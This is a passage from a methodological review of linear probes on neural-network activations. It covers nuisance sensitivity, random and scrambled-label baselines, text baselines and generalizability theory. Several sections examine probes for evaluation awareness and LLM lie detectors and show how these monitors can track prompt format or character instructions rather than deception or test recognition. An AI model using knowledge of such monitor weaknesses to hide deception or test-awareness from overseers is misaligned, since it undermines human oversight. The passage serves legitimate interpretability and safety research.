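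The experiment also shows how using the same activation for two readouts can inflate their agreement. Where a rating and its probe were positively and significantly associated, the probe explained 2.0% of the rating's variance when averaged over the reply before the question, but 13.6% at the token that begins the answer. The model computes its rating from that token's activation, and Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that the probe there may partly measure the rating itself. The question also changed the state they wanted to measure, moving probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the start of the model's next ordinary reply.

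Building a full matrix would require few new tools. Bajwa and Poesio have probes for deception, sycophancy and high stakes in one model, with three pooling rules for each, but they tested each behaviour on its own data. Scoring one common set of texts with all nine combinations would give 36 correlations, and three concepts are enough to begin checking whether the pattern of correlations between concepts is stable. The texts would have to include each behaviour without the others, such as honest flattery and low-stakes lies. A behavioural measure of each concept would add an independent method, which the pooling rules do not provide.

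## Can two equally accurate probes measure different things?

Two probes can have the same AUROC and still respond differently when something other than the target concept changes. The score T + αN from the discussion of construct validity ranks texts perfectly, as T alone does, but it rises by α when an edit adds the nuisance N and leaves the target T unchanged. Ayal Klein, who gives this example in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, also measured how much real probes differ in this way.

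Real scores are noisy, so AUROC can be higher for a worse measure of the target. Suppose the nuisance N agrees with the target T in 90% of the test texts. In a random pair of one positive and one negative text, there is an 81% chance that the nuisance is present only in the positive text, which widens the gap between their T + αN scores from 1 to 1 + α. The nuisance narrows the gap in only 1% of pairs. A probe that mixes in the nuisance can therefore rank these texts better than one that measures the target alone.

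### Measuring sensitivity to a nuisance

Klein's measure of nuisance sensitivity compares the effect of changing the nuisance with the effect of changing the target:

sensitivity = (mean change in score when an edit flips only N) / (mean score with T − mean score without T)

The numerator is positive if the score moves in the direction that the training correlation would predict. The denominator comes from texts in which T and N are uncorrelated. A sensitivity of 0 means the edits have no net effect on the score, and a sensitivity of 1 means they move it as far as a change of target class would. For the score T + αN, the sensitivity is α.

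The measure depends on edits that change only the nuisance. Klein used crowd workers' rewrites of restaurant reviews, where the target was the opinion of the service and the nuisance was the opinion of the food. For biographies of surgeons and nurses, a language model swapped pronouns, gendered nouns and first names. For product reviews, it added or removed either negation ("doesn't work" became "fails") or references to the writer ("Would recommend" became "I would recommend").

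To screen out bad edits, Klein also had two judge models compare each edited text with its original, without labels showing which was which, and kept only the edits that both accepted. This left 93% of the gender edits but only 41% of the food edits (86 pairs). Klein then used placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, to measure how much scores move when neither the target nor the nuisance changes. The median placebo shift was between 0.01 and 0.06.

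### Results for accuracy-matched probes

Klein fitted 70 ordinary probes per setting to mean-pooled activations from each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The probes covered seven layers and three fitting methods, including difference of means and logistic regression. In the training texts, the nuisance variable matched the target 50%, 70% or 90% of the time (correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.8).

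The table gives results for 90% agreement. It includes only probes statistically equivalent to the most accurate one, meaning the 90% confidence interval for the difference in AUROC lay between −0.01 and 0.01.

| Target | Nuisance | Best AUROC, Qwen / Gemma | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of service | Opinion of food | 0.966 / 0.979 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
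| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.998 / 0.998 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | Negation | 0.992 / 0.994 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative product review | First person | 0.993 / 0.994 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

One "service" probe has a sensitivity of 0.83 to food, meaning that reversing what a review says about the food moves its service score 83% of the way from one service class to the other. For another probe with equivalent accuracy, the score moves 54% of the way. Neither is a good measure of service alone, and you can't tell from their AUROCs which is worse.

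Across probes with competitive accuracy, the rank correlation between AUROC and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 for restaurant reviews to +0.38 for biographies, both in Gemma. More accurate probes tended to be less sensitive to food in the reviews but more sensitive to gender in the biographies. A researcher who always picks the most accurate probe would therefore get a purer measure for the reviews and a less pure one for the biographies.

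Testing whether probes respond to the target is also not enough to show that they measure the same thing. On restaurant reviews, all the probes within 0.01 of the best AUROC responded strongly to edits of the service opinion, with shifts of 0.84 to 1.19 on the same scale. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, they all had convergent evidence but differed in discriminant evidence.

### Why probes respond to a nuisance

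The product reviews show that correlations in the training data affect probes more than correlations in ordinary language do. Negation naturally accompanies complaints and appeared in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while first-person references appeared about equally often in both. If this natural association caused the problem, probes should respond more to negation. But when both nuisances agreed with the target in 90% of training texts, median sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for first person and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation.

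A probe may use a nuisance feature even when that can't improve its accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches the same solution when a boundary can separate the classes perfectly.

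A made-up case with four training examples shows how this happens. The first number in each activation represents the concept and the second represents the nuisance.

| Example | Activation | Score with w = (1, 0) | Score with w = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Positive | (3, −1) | 3 | 2 |
| Negative | (−1, −1) | −1 | −2 |
| Negative | (−3, 1) | −3 | −2 |

Both directions classify everything correctly. The margin is the smallest absolute score divided by the length of w, which is 1 for the first direction and 2/√2, or about 1.4, for the second. The fitting procedure therefore selects the second direction, which gives the nuisance as much weight as the concept. Flipping the nuisance from −1 to 1 changes the second direction's score by 2, half the gap of 4 between the classes.

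The nuisance agrees with the concept in half of these examples, so it has no overall correlation with the label. But it agrees in the two examples closest to the boundary, which is enough to make the probe sensitive to it. Balancing the training data overall may therefore not remove all of this sensitivity.

Overlap between concept directions is another cause. On restaurant reviews, the directions for service and food had cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.83, so a probe aligned with one will partly measure the other. In Klein's simulations with balanced training data, increasing this overlap made ordinary probes much more sensitive to the nuisance concept but lowered their AUROC by at most 0.03.

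### Remedies and their cost

Training on balanced data, in which the nuisance agrees with the target half the time, removed most of the systematic effect. Net sensitivity among the most accurate probes stayed within 0.08 of zero for biographies and both kinds of product-review edit, but ranged from 0.02 to 0.28 for restaurant reviews in Qwen. Individual restaurant reviews in Qwen still shifted by a median of 0.25 in either direction, compared with 0.06 for placebo edits, so the average is low partly because opposite shifts cancel out.

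The best AUROC for Qwen on restaurant reviews was 0.924 with balanced data and 0.966 at 90% agreement. This gap overstates how much balancing hurts the probe, because balancing also changed the test data, so a probe can no longer gain accuracy by using the nuisance. The practical difficulty is finding enough texts that combine, for example, good food with bad service.

When the training data can't be balanced, a researcher can choose the probe with the highest AUROC on texts where target and nuisance conflict. This requires nuisance labels but no edits. This stress test doesn't establish validity, since a score of −N would also rank the conflicting texts perfectly. A noise-free score of T + αN with α < 1 would pass too, because positives score 1 and negatives score α. With noise, errors increase as α grows, because the gap between positives and negatives is 1 − α.

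Another remedy is to erase the nuisance before fitting the probe. Within each target class, Klein subtracted the mean activation without the nuisance from the mean with it, then removed the resulting directions from the activations. The table shows average sensitivity at 90% agreement, with Qwen first and Gemma second.

| Nuisance | Most accurate probe | Best ordinary probe on conflicting texts | Best on conflicting texts, erased probes included |
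|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.69 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.26 | 0.34 / 0.11 |
| Gender | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.03 / 0.02 |
| Negation | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| First person | 0.17 / 0.10 | 0.11 / 0.08 | 0.07 / 0.04 |

Selecting ordinary probes on conflicting texts lowered AUROC by at most 0.012 on average, and including erased probes lowered it by at most 0.007. These losses are small compared with the large reduction in sensitivity. Erasure is riskier when it relies on a classifier trained to detect the nuisance. Kumar and colleagues show that such a classifier may also use features of the target, so removing its direction can damage the information the researcher wanted to keep.

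### Mean pooling and the last token

Klein repeated the Qwen experiment using the last token instead of mean pooling. The results are at 90% agreement for probes within 0.01 of the best AUROC.

| Nuisance | Best AUROC, mean | Best AUROC, last token | Sensitivity, mean | Sensitivity, last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.966 | 0.968 | 0.46–0.89 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Gender | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.10–0.74 |
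| Negation | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.01–0.03 |
| First person | 0.993 | 0.987 | 0.11–0.25 | 0.05–0.13 |

The overall pattern holds under both readout rules, but neither rule gives lower sensitivity to every nuisance variable. Switching to the last token roughly halves sensitivity to first-person references but raises the highest sensitivity to gender from 0.42 to 0.74. The occupation probe's best AUROC stays at 0.998.

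The remedies can also reduce AUROC by more than they did in the four main settings. For toxic comments, with mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance, selecting a last-token probe on conflicting texts lowered sensitivity from 0.67 to 0.09 but reduced AUROC by 0.156. Klein reports this setting only in an appendix because the judges rejected most of its edits.

The sizes of these effects are uncertain, particularly for restaurant reviews. With all 210 food edits instead of the 86 accepted ones, Qwen's range for mean pooling rises from 0.46–0.89 to 0.61–1.15. Two other language models rated 12% and 22% of a sample of accepted negation edits as faulty, mostly because the edits changed a fact or the strength of an opinion. The study also covers only linear probes on two fairly small models. It tests each probe against one named nuisance at a time, so a probe that doesn't respond to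 gender could still respond to text length.

### Probes for test awareness and lying

Evaluation-awareness probes, which matter for safety, have the same problem. Researchers usually train them on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, which differ in format as well as purpose. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) compares a probe trained this way with one trained on evaluation and ordinary prompts in both formats. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as an evaluation, using last-token activations from Llama-3.1-8B.

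| Prompts | Usual training data | Format-balanced training data |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Ordinary user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Conversational test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The two probes give similar results in the first two rows. The last two rows show that the usual probe detects the benchmark format. It is less clear that the balanced probe detects evaluation. All the conversational test prompts came from one dataset of dialogues, and the probe's test examples came from the same sources as its training examples, so it may have learned to recognise that dataset.

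Lie detectors can differ just as sharply in what they measure. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked models to play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as a normal assistant. On Llama-3.3-70B, two existing probes separated the characters' false answers from the assistant's true ones with AUROCs of 0.901 and 0.906. But the characters and the assistant were also given different instructions at the start of the conversation.

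When von Klinski and colleagues placed both kinds of answer after the same character instruction, the two probes' AUROCs became 0.328 and 0.901. The probe that scored 0.328 uses the activations at the model's reply to the question "Did you lie?" A model playing a flat-earther may treat the statement that the Earth is round as the lie, so this probe could be tracking the character's beliefs.

Both probes failed another test, in which the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. The prompt asked for an answer in square brackets, and the answers to 7 + 6 were "(13)" and "[11]". The AUROCs were 0.141 and 0.032, so both probes usually ranked the wrong answer as more truthful. A new probe, whose training data included instructions to answer incorrectly, scored 1.000. Its training makes that unsurprising, but it also scored 0.976 when both answers followed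 the same character instruction.

Passing tests for known nuisances doesn't rule out others. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on tests for obedience, the likelihood of an answer and a character's private beliefs, but it scored only 0.171 when true and false answers shared a character instruction.

### Image probes trained without the concept

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) deliberately trained probes to detect another probe's false positives. They first trained an ordinary probe for an object, such as a horse, on activations from the image classifier ResNet-50. They then collected 50 pictures that this probe had wrongly flagged as containing a horse, and trained a second probe to separate them from other pictures without a horse. Over 148 objects, the second probes identified the real object with 74% accuracy, compared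 with 81% for the ordinary probes.

The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues take this as evidence that ordinary probes rely heavily on things that accompany the object, such as pasture. But the first probe selected the second probe's positive examples, which would make the two directions similar in any case. Some of those pictures may also contain animals that look like horses.

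In a more direct test, they replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with random images that did not contain the object. The ordinary probe's accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, close to the chance level of 50%, while the accuracy of a probe trained to respond only where the object appears fell from 63% to 59%. Someone who chose the more accurate probe on normal pictures would therefore have chosen the one that did worse on the altered pictures. Averaging activations over positions in the picture, the image equivalent of mean pooling, raised the ordinary probe's accuracy on altered pictures by only two percentage points.

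### Separating several known concepts

Probes can separate concepts well when the concepts are uncorrelated in the training data. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and controlled the correlation between pairs of concepts. Without correlations, probes on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B detected their own concepts almost perfectly and were at chance on the others. Performance was stable up to a correlation of about 0.5 and then declined. This is consistent with Klein's results, where sensitivity to gender in Qwen was at most 0.14 at a correlation of 0.4 but reached 0.42 at 0.8.

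Sparse autoencoders identified these concepts less well than probes did until the correlation reached about 0.9. Most of their features responded to one concept, but fully recovering a concept usually took about ten features. Mueller and colleagues then steered the models with the single feature that best matched each concept, and measured the effects with separate probes at the final layer. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, the effect on the intended concept was on average a quarter of the combined effects on all the others. A feature that responds to one concept may therefore still affect others substantially when researchers use it to steer the model.

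Equally accurate probes can also read the same concept from different parts of the activations. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) used logistic regression and an erasure method called LEACE to find two small sets of directions that carry gender information in BERT, an older language model. Each set preserved as much of this information as the full activations. Removing the LEACE set left almost no detectable gender information, but removing the logistic regression set left a great deal. So if removing a logistic regression probe's directions does not change the model's behaviour, the model may still be using gender information from other directions.

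## What score would a direction with no meaning get?

A direction that has nothing to do with the concept can score an AUROC well above 0.5. Chance is 0.5 if researchers fix the layer and the sign of the score before they see any results, but many published probe scores come from the best of 20 to 80 layers, and some papers count a separation with either sign as a success. The positive and negative examples in real test sets also differ in wording and format, so even a random direction often separates them to some extent.

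### The best layer, in either direction

Research on evaluation awareness uses both of these rules. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, report the distance of the best layer's AUROC from 0.5. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, builds each direction from activations at one token but scores texts by the mean over all tokens. This mismatch makes the sign of the score hard to interpret, so Manek also reads AUROC as separation in either direction. In effect, both studies report

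score = largest |AUROC − 0.5| over all layers

AUROCs of 0.3 and 0.7 are both 0.2 away from 0.5. Adding 0.5 to that distance gives 0.7 in both cases, which can be called the folded AUROC.

If a score is pure noise and the test has n texts per class, its AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of √((2n + 1) / (12n²)), which is 0.029 for 200 texts per class and 0.058 for 50. If the layers are independent and their AUROCs are roughly normal, the average best folded AUROC across layers is as follows.

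| Independent layers | 200 texts per class | 50 texts per class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| 30 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so testing every layer usually gives fewer independent tries than there are layers. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) estimates the effective number of tries at between 4.0 and 44.5 for the 15 models that Chaudhary and colleagues tested.

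### Why arbitrary directions separate real texts

Sampling noise shrinks as the test set grows, but a larger test set doesn't remove real differences between the two classes of text. If one class consists of multiple-choice questions and the other of ordinary requests, their mean activations differ along many directions at once, and a random direction picks up some of that difference. Noël's approximation is

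average of d′² ≈ |δ|² / total variance within classes

folded AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where d′ is the gap between the classes along the direction, in standard deviations, δ is the difference between the class means, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the whole difference lay along one typical direction among thousands, d′ would be tiny. Noël measured a ratio 100 to 1,000 times larger than that. The formula predicts a folded AUROC of 0.570 for a random direction at a single layer, and the measured average was 0.599.

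If the AUROCs of random directions are normally distributed around 0.5, an average distance of 0.099 from 0.5 implies a standard deviation of about 0.12. The best AUROC from four independent layers would then average 0.68, and the best from ten would average 0.73, regardless of how many texts the test contained.

The spread of scores from random directions depends on the test set, so researchers have to measure it. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) gave a language model biographies that contained a deliberately wrong year and had it split them into single claims. Yen then tested whether a probe could separate 108 claims in which the model restored the true year from 62 in which it copied the wrong one. At the last layer, 95% of random directions scored between 0.09 and 0.91. The probe scored 0.98, which was still significant after correction for the 21 layers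 tested. It was no longer significant when Yen drew random directions that varied in the same pattern as the claims' activations.

The average AUROC over random directions is 0.5 on any test set, because every direction has an opposite whose AUROC is equally far on the other side of 0.5. The average is therefore not a useful check. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, also report the spread, which was narrow at every layer of six models. This supports their finding that a probe for evaluation awareness reached at least 0.7 at its best layer. They then correlated the probe's scores with a language model's ratings of how openly each reply showed awareness of a test, and took the highest correlation over layers. Random directions reached a higher correlation than the probe in four of the six models.

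### Control tasks

A probe can also score highly by memorising its training labels, a problem Hewitt and Liang (2019) addressed in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can only learn these tags by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

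| Probe and layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The MLP's extra 0.1 points came with a much greater capacity to memorise. The first layer scores higher on accuracy but the second scores higher on selectivity, so the choice of statistic also changes which layer looks best. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from easier access to each word's identity.

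Control accuracy, however, depends on the activations as well as the probe, because activations that identify words clearly make the random tags easier to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after its own method scored 74.48% on a control task. That score would have made the method the least selective probe tested, which conflicted with the paper's other experiments.

A simpler control is to shuffle the training labels. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes for a three-way classification were 69% to 91% accurate with the real labels and averaged 33.2%, almost exactly chance, with shuffled ones. Chance is easy to state there because accuracy over three classes can't be folded. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies selectivity to AUROC by subtracting the control probes' AUROC from the real probe's.

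### Evaluation-awareness probes with scrambled labels

The difference-of-means directions in Manek's study never see the labels of the texts they score, so memorising those labels isn't the problem. Noël therefore kept the whole procedure and scrambled only the labels that give the direction its meaning. Manek's training set has 204 questions, each with one answer that indicates an evaluation and one that indicates deployment. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two answers to question i, then

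real direction = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)

content-free direction = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. The questions, activations, pooling and choice of the best layer stay the same, but the direction no longer depends on which answer means "evaluation".

Noël drew 200 such directions for each of four Qwen2.5 models. Manek's released code formats the prompts in two ways and doesn't record which one produced the published numbers, so Noël ran both. Across the eight combinations of model and format, the average distance from 0.5 for content-free directions was 70% to 116% of the published distance. For the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters), the published distance was 0.211, and content-free directions averaged 0.148 with one format and 0.206 with the other. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published distance of 0.190 was below the content-free average under both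 formats (0.220 and 0.203).

A fair comparison also has to account for how much the control varies. Three of the four models exceeded the control by two standard deviations under one format, but none did under both formats. An unrecorded formatting choice thus determines which models appear to have a signal.

As with Yen, the result depends on the type of control. Noël built new directions for seven models. The real score was below the scrambled-label control in three of them and below a random-direction control in six. The random directions changed faster from layer to layer, so they had more independent chances to reach a high maximum.

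The test items make high scores easy to get. The 400 texts come from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of tests of what models know about their own situation. The evaluation items are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the deployment items are real user requests. A classifier given only the words in each text separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out items, using clues such as "choice" in evaluation items and "write" in deployment items. Length alone gave 0.595. A probe could therefore do well on these items by responding to format, as Devbunova also found by comparing training sets. The word classifier's score doesn't show that it is a better detector than the probes, because it trained on labels from this test set and they did not.

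The problem extends beyond evaluation awareness. Noël also tested probes for refusal (a model's declining of harmful requests). A word classifier separates the refusal test texts too, with a score of 0.993. Across evaluation awareness and refusal, only 3 of 11 combinations of model and concept exceeded the scrambled-label control by two standard deviations. However, refusal scores were near the maximum of 1, which left little room to exceed the control by that much.

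### Two published claims after correction

Chaudhary and colleagues reported that evaluation awareness rises with model size across 15 models of 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Noise alone could produce this trend if larger models had more independent layers to choose from. Noël estimated how much layer choice added to each model's score and subtracted it. This contribution made up 30% of the median model's score but barely rose with size, so subtracting it lowered the correlation between score and size only from 0.600 to 0.561.

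This claim therefore still holds after correcting for layer choice. It has not been tested with the scrambled-label control, which would require the original training prompts and new runs of models with up to 70 billion parameters. Noël's other experiments, which vary the wording of the training prompts, also give reasons to doubt comparisons between models.

Manek's main claim concerns the depth of the best layer. In the Qwen2.5 family, it was about 97% of the way through the network for the 3-billion-parameter model and 2% to 3% for the two largest. When Noël resampled the test items, the best layer moved across 26% of the network for the median model and up to 83% for one model. AUROC is nearly the same at many layers, so small changes in the data determine which layer scores highest. The depth may still shift with model size, but a single best layer per model can't show that it does.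 The distribution of best layers over resamples would be more informative.

Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, so its peak at a depth of 0.021 is at the first layer. Manek records activations as they enter each layer, so each activation at this point appears to be a fixed vector for its token, because attention has not yet added any context. Even if the shift is real, a high score there more likely reflects the words in the test items than any recognition of a test.

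### What the text alone gives away

*Excess Separability* (2026), which concerns whether a model has seen benchmark questions in training, asks researchers to report two controls, one with randomised labels and one with the strongest classifier they can build from surface differences. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns the second into a scale. The floor F is the score that a simple description of the input achieves, and the ceiling C is the best score that the full input allows. For a probe score R,

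share recovered = (R − F) / (C − F)

Garg applied this to four published sets of language-model probes, with a ceiling of 1. For statements and conversations, the floor came from short runs of characters or words. For the board game Othello, it came from a record of who placed each disc, ignoring later colour flips. The scores below are accuracies, except those for New York, which are shares of variance explained.

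| What the probe predicts | Floor | Published probe | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22–0.36 | −16% to 4% |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
| A user's age, gender, education or status | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 | too little room to tell |

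So an accuracy of 0.94 for a user attribute is much weaker evidence than 0.97 for truth. In the Othello rows, the definition of the labels also matters. A linear probe does worse than the simple record when it predicts a square's colour, but recovers almost all of the room above that record when it predicts whose disc is on the square. Probes for the coordinates of places around the world and in the United States also did well, recovering 63% to 77% of the room above the floor.

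A probe's score can also fall because the best achievable score has fallen. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, then tested them on noisier studies. The probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best achievable score fell from 0.82 to 0.47, so the share recovered rose slightly, from 78% to 82%.

### Emotions from averaged word vectors

Static word vectors are a stronger text baseline. Each word gets one vector that summarises which other words it tends to appear with, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated several published probing studies using the average of these vectors over each text, which ignores word order.

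One was a 2026 study by Sofroniew and colleagues, who found directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 using stories that never name the emotion. The original stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another model had written from the same prompt. On topics left out of training, difference-of-means directions in the averaged word vectors separated each emotion from the other eleven with a mean AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. Directions built only from the vectors of the emotion words reached 0.75 to 0.80.

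Even when the emotion word is banned, a probe may still be responding to vocabulary, because stories about grief have many other words in common. In a collection of human-written comments, removing every comment with an emotion word or synonym lowered the AUC by only about 0.01.

Language models did better than averaged word vectors on other tasks. The word vectors separated descriptions of pain from control sentences with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for 25 language models. The word vectors were much worse at separating pain from intense positive experiences (0.66 to 0.71), which all 25 models could do.

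Unlike scrambled labels, word vectors carry information about the concept, so a probe that only matches their accuracy can still be meaningful. But its accuracy gives no reason to think the network computes anything about emotion beyond the associations of individual words.

### Where emotion vectors peak

In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the work of Sofroniew and colleagues using Gemma 2 27B, a model without chat training. Hollowell also measured how much of the emotion geometry was already present in the model's static token vectors, before any layer had run. The main axis of the emotion vectors correlated 0.48 with human ratings of pleasantness at that point and 0.72 about two-thirds of the way through the network. The second axis's correlation with arousal, which separates excited from calm states, rose from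 0.18 to 0.67. The layers therefore raise the correlation much more for arousal than for pleasantness.

Hollowell then ran the vectors over 47,274 documents and found the token where each one scored highest. For 52.6% of the 171 vectors, that token was a number, a punctuation mark or other symbol, white space, or a function word. The share of irrelevant peaks is probably higher, because Hollowell did not judge whether the remaining words fitted the emotion. In a comparison with 200 random directions, 51.5% of the emotion vectors' peaks and 66.0% of the random directions' peaks fell on such tokens. Much of the problem therefore comes from looking at extreme scores in this collection, though the emotion vectors peak on meaningful words more often than the random directions.

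Eight of ten vectors related to joy had the same top token, a digit in a placeholder for a person's name. Among the highest-scoring documents, 148 contained the vector's own emotion word, but the peak fell on that word in only 9 of them.

The passages around the peaks usually expressed the matching emotion. Every vector also scored higher on its own stories than on ordinary text, by a median of 2.1 standard deviations, partly because Hollowell built the vectors from those stories. A peak can help find an emotional passage, but it is a poor guide to which word carries the emotion.

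### What a cleared baseline establishes

Each baseline removes one explanation for a high score and leaves others.

| Baseline the score exceeds | What this makes unlikely | What could still explain the score |
|---|---|---|
| Best of several layers of noise | Luck in choosing the layer | Any consistent difference between the test texts |
| Random directions | A difference that most directions would pick up | Anything the training and test contrasts share |
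| Scrambled training labels | An effect of the procedure and texts without the labels | A nuisance that follows the labels, such as format |
| Classifier or word vectors on the same text | The information that this baseline can use | Information that a better text baseline would find |

Klein's restaurant probes, for example, would probably beat scrambled labels easily, although some of them respond to food almost as strongly as to service.

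The last row depends heavily on which baseline researchers choose. When Barenholtz predicted the latitude of places from their names, Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, explained 77% of the variance. Averaged word vectors explained 61% and static vectors trained for each place's Wikipedia article explained 79%, so Pythia clearly beats the first baseline but only matches the second. The article vectors have an advantage because each is already linked to the right place, while a language model has to identify the place from its name.

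A score that fails to beat a baseline doesn't show that the network lacks the concept. Garg notes that the user-attribute probes can't show whether the network represents the user, because the conversations were written to reveal the attributes. To settle the question, researchers need test texts whose wording doesn't give away the answer, as in the transfer from number comparisons to translations, where the text baseline was at chance and the probe could therefore beat it.

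## How much of a probe score belongs to the model?

Suppose one model scores 0.70 on a probe for evaluation awareness and another scores 0.65. The first model may distinguish tests from ordinary use more clearly, or the researcher's prompts may happen to suit it. Beating a baseline of content-free directions doesn't show which explanation is right, because both scores could reflect real information about evaluation and still reverse order when someone rewords the prompts. Researchers can use generalizability theory to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from the models and how much from the measurement method.

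### Facets, universe scores and variance components

Generalizability theory splits the single error term of classical test theory by source. In *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance*, Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam (1965) give the example of a person weighed at 11:00 on the machine in Dr King's office, with Nurse Thompson as the observer. Anyone relying on the result would usually accept a different hour, machine or nurse. The hour, machine and observer are called facets, and the person is the object of measurement. The person's average score over all acceptable combinations of conditions is the universe score, which replaces the true score of classical theory. Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam set out the full theory in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972).

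The object of measurement depends on the question. When we compare models with a probe, the object is the model, and the facets include the prompts, the test texts and the code. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' responses, treats the response as the object and the model that rates it as a facet.

In a generalizability study, researchers usually measure every object under every combination of conditions, then use analysis of variance to estimate how much each source contributes to the total variance. A prompt's main effect raises or lowers every model's score by the same amount. A model-by-prompt interaction affects some models' scores more than others, so changing the prompt can change the models' ranking.

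Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, describe a study of 20 disaster survivors. Two interviewers spoke to each survivor, and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. Real differences between survivors had a variance of 1.84, but the survivor-by-interviewer interaction was almost as large, at 1.82. The survivor-by-rater interaction was only 0.27, and the unexplained residual was 1.58. The generalizability coefficient is the share of variance that reflects real differences between survivors:

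1.84 / (1.84 + 1.82 + 0.27 + 1.58) = 0.33

With two interviewers and two raters, the coefficient rises to 0.56. Based on the same components, it would rise to 0.48 with only a second interviewer added and to 0.40 with only a second rater added.

### The formula for prompts and items

For models tested with k prompts and n blocks of items, Noël uses this version of the coefficient:

coefficient = V(model) / (V(model) + V(model × prompt)/k + V(model × item)/n + V(residual)/(kn))

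Each V is a variance component. Averaging over more prompts shrinks the terms divided by k, and averaging over more items shrinks those divided by n. Suppose the components are 1 for model, 4 for model-by-prompt, 0.3 for model-by-item and 1 for the residual.

| Prompts | Item blocks | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 / (1 + 4 + 0.3 + 1) | 0.16 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 / (1 + 4 + 0.003 + 0.01) | 0.20 |
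| 16 | 1 | 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.3 + 0.06) | 0.62 |
| 16 | 100 | 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.003 + 0.001) | 0.80 |

Using a hundred times as many items barely helps here, because the model-by-prompt term stays at 4 as long as there is only one prompt. A larger test set also makes the score look more precise than it is, because the usual confidence interval for an AUROC narrows with more texts but doesn't include the variation from changing the prompt.

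The formula omits main effects because they don't affect rankings when every model gets the same prompts. They do matter when reporting a level, such as "this model scores 0.70", or comparing scores from two papers that used different prompts. A second coefficient, Φ, therefore counts main effects as error. In the survivor study, Φ is 0.29 with one interviewer and one rater, compared with 0.33 for the ranking coefficient.

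### How the choice of prompt can reverse a trend

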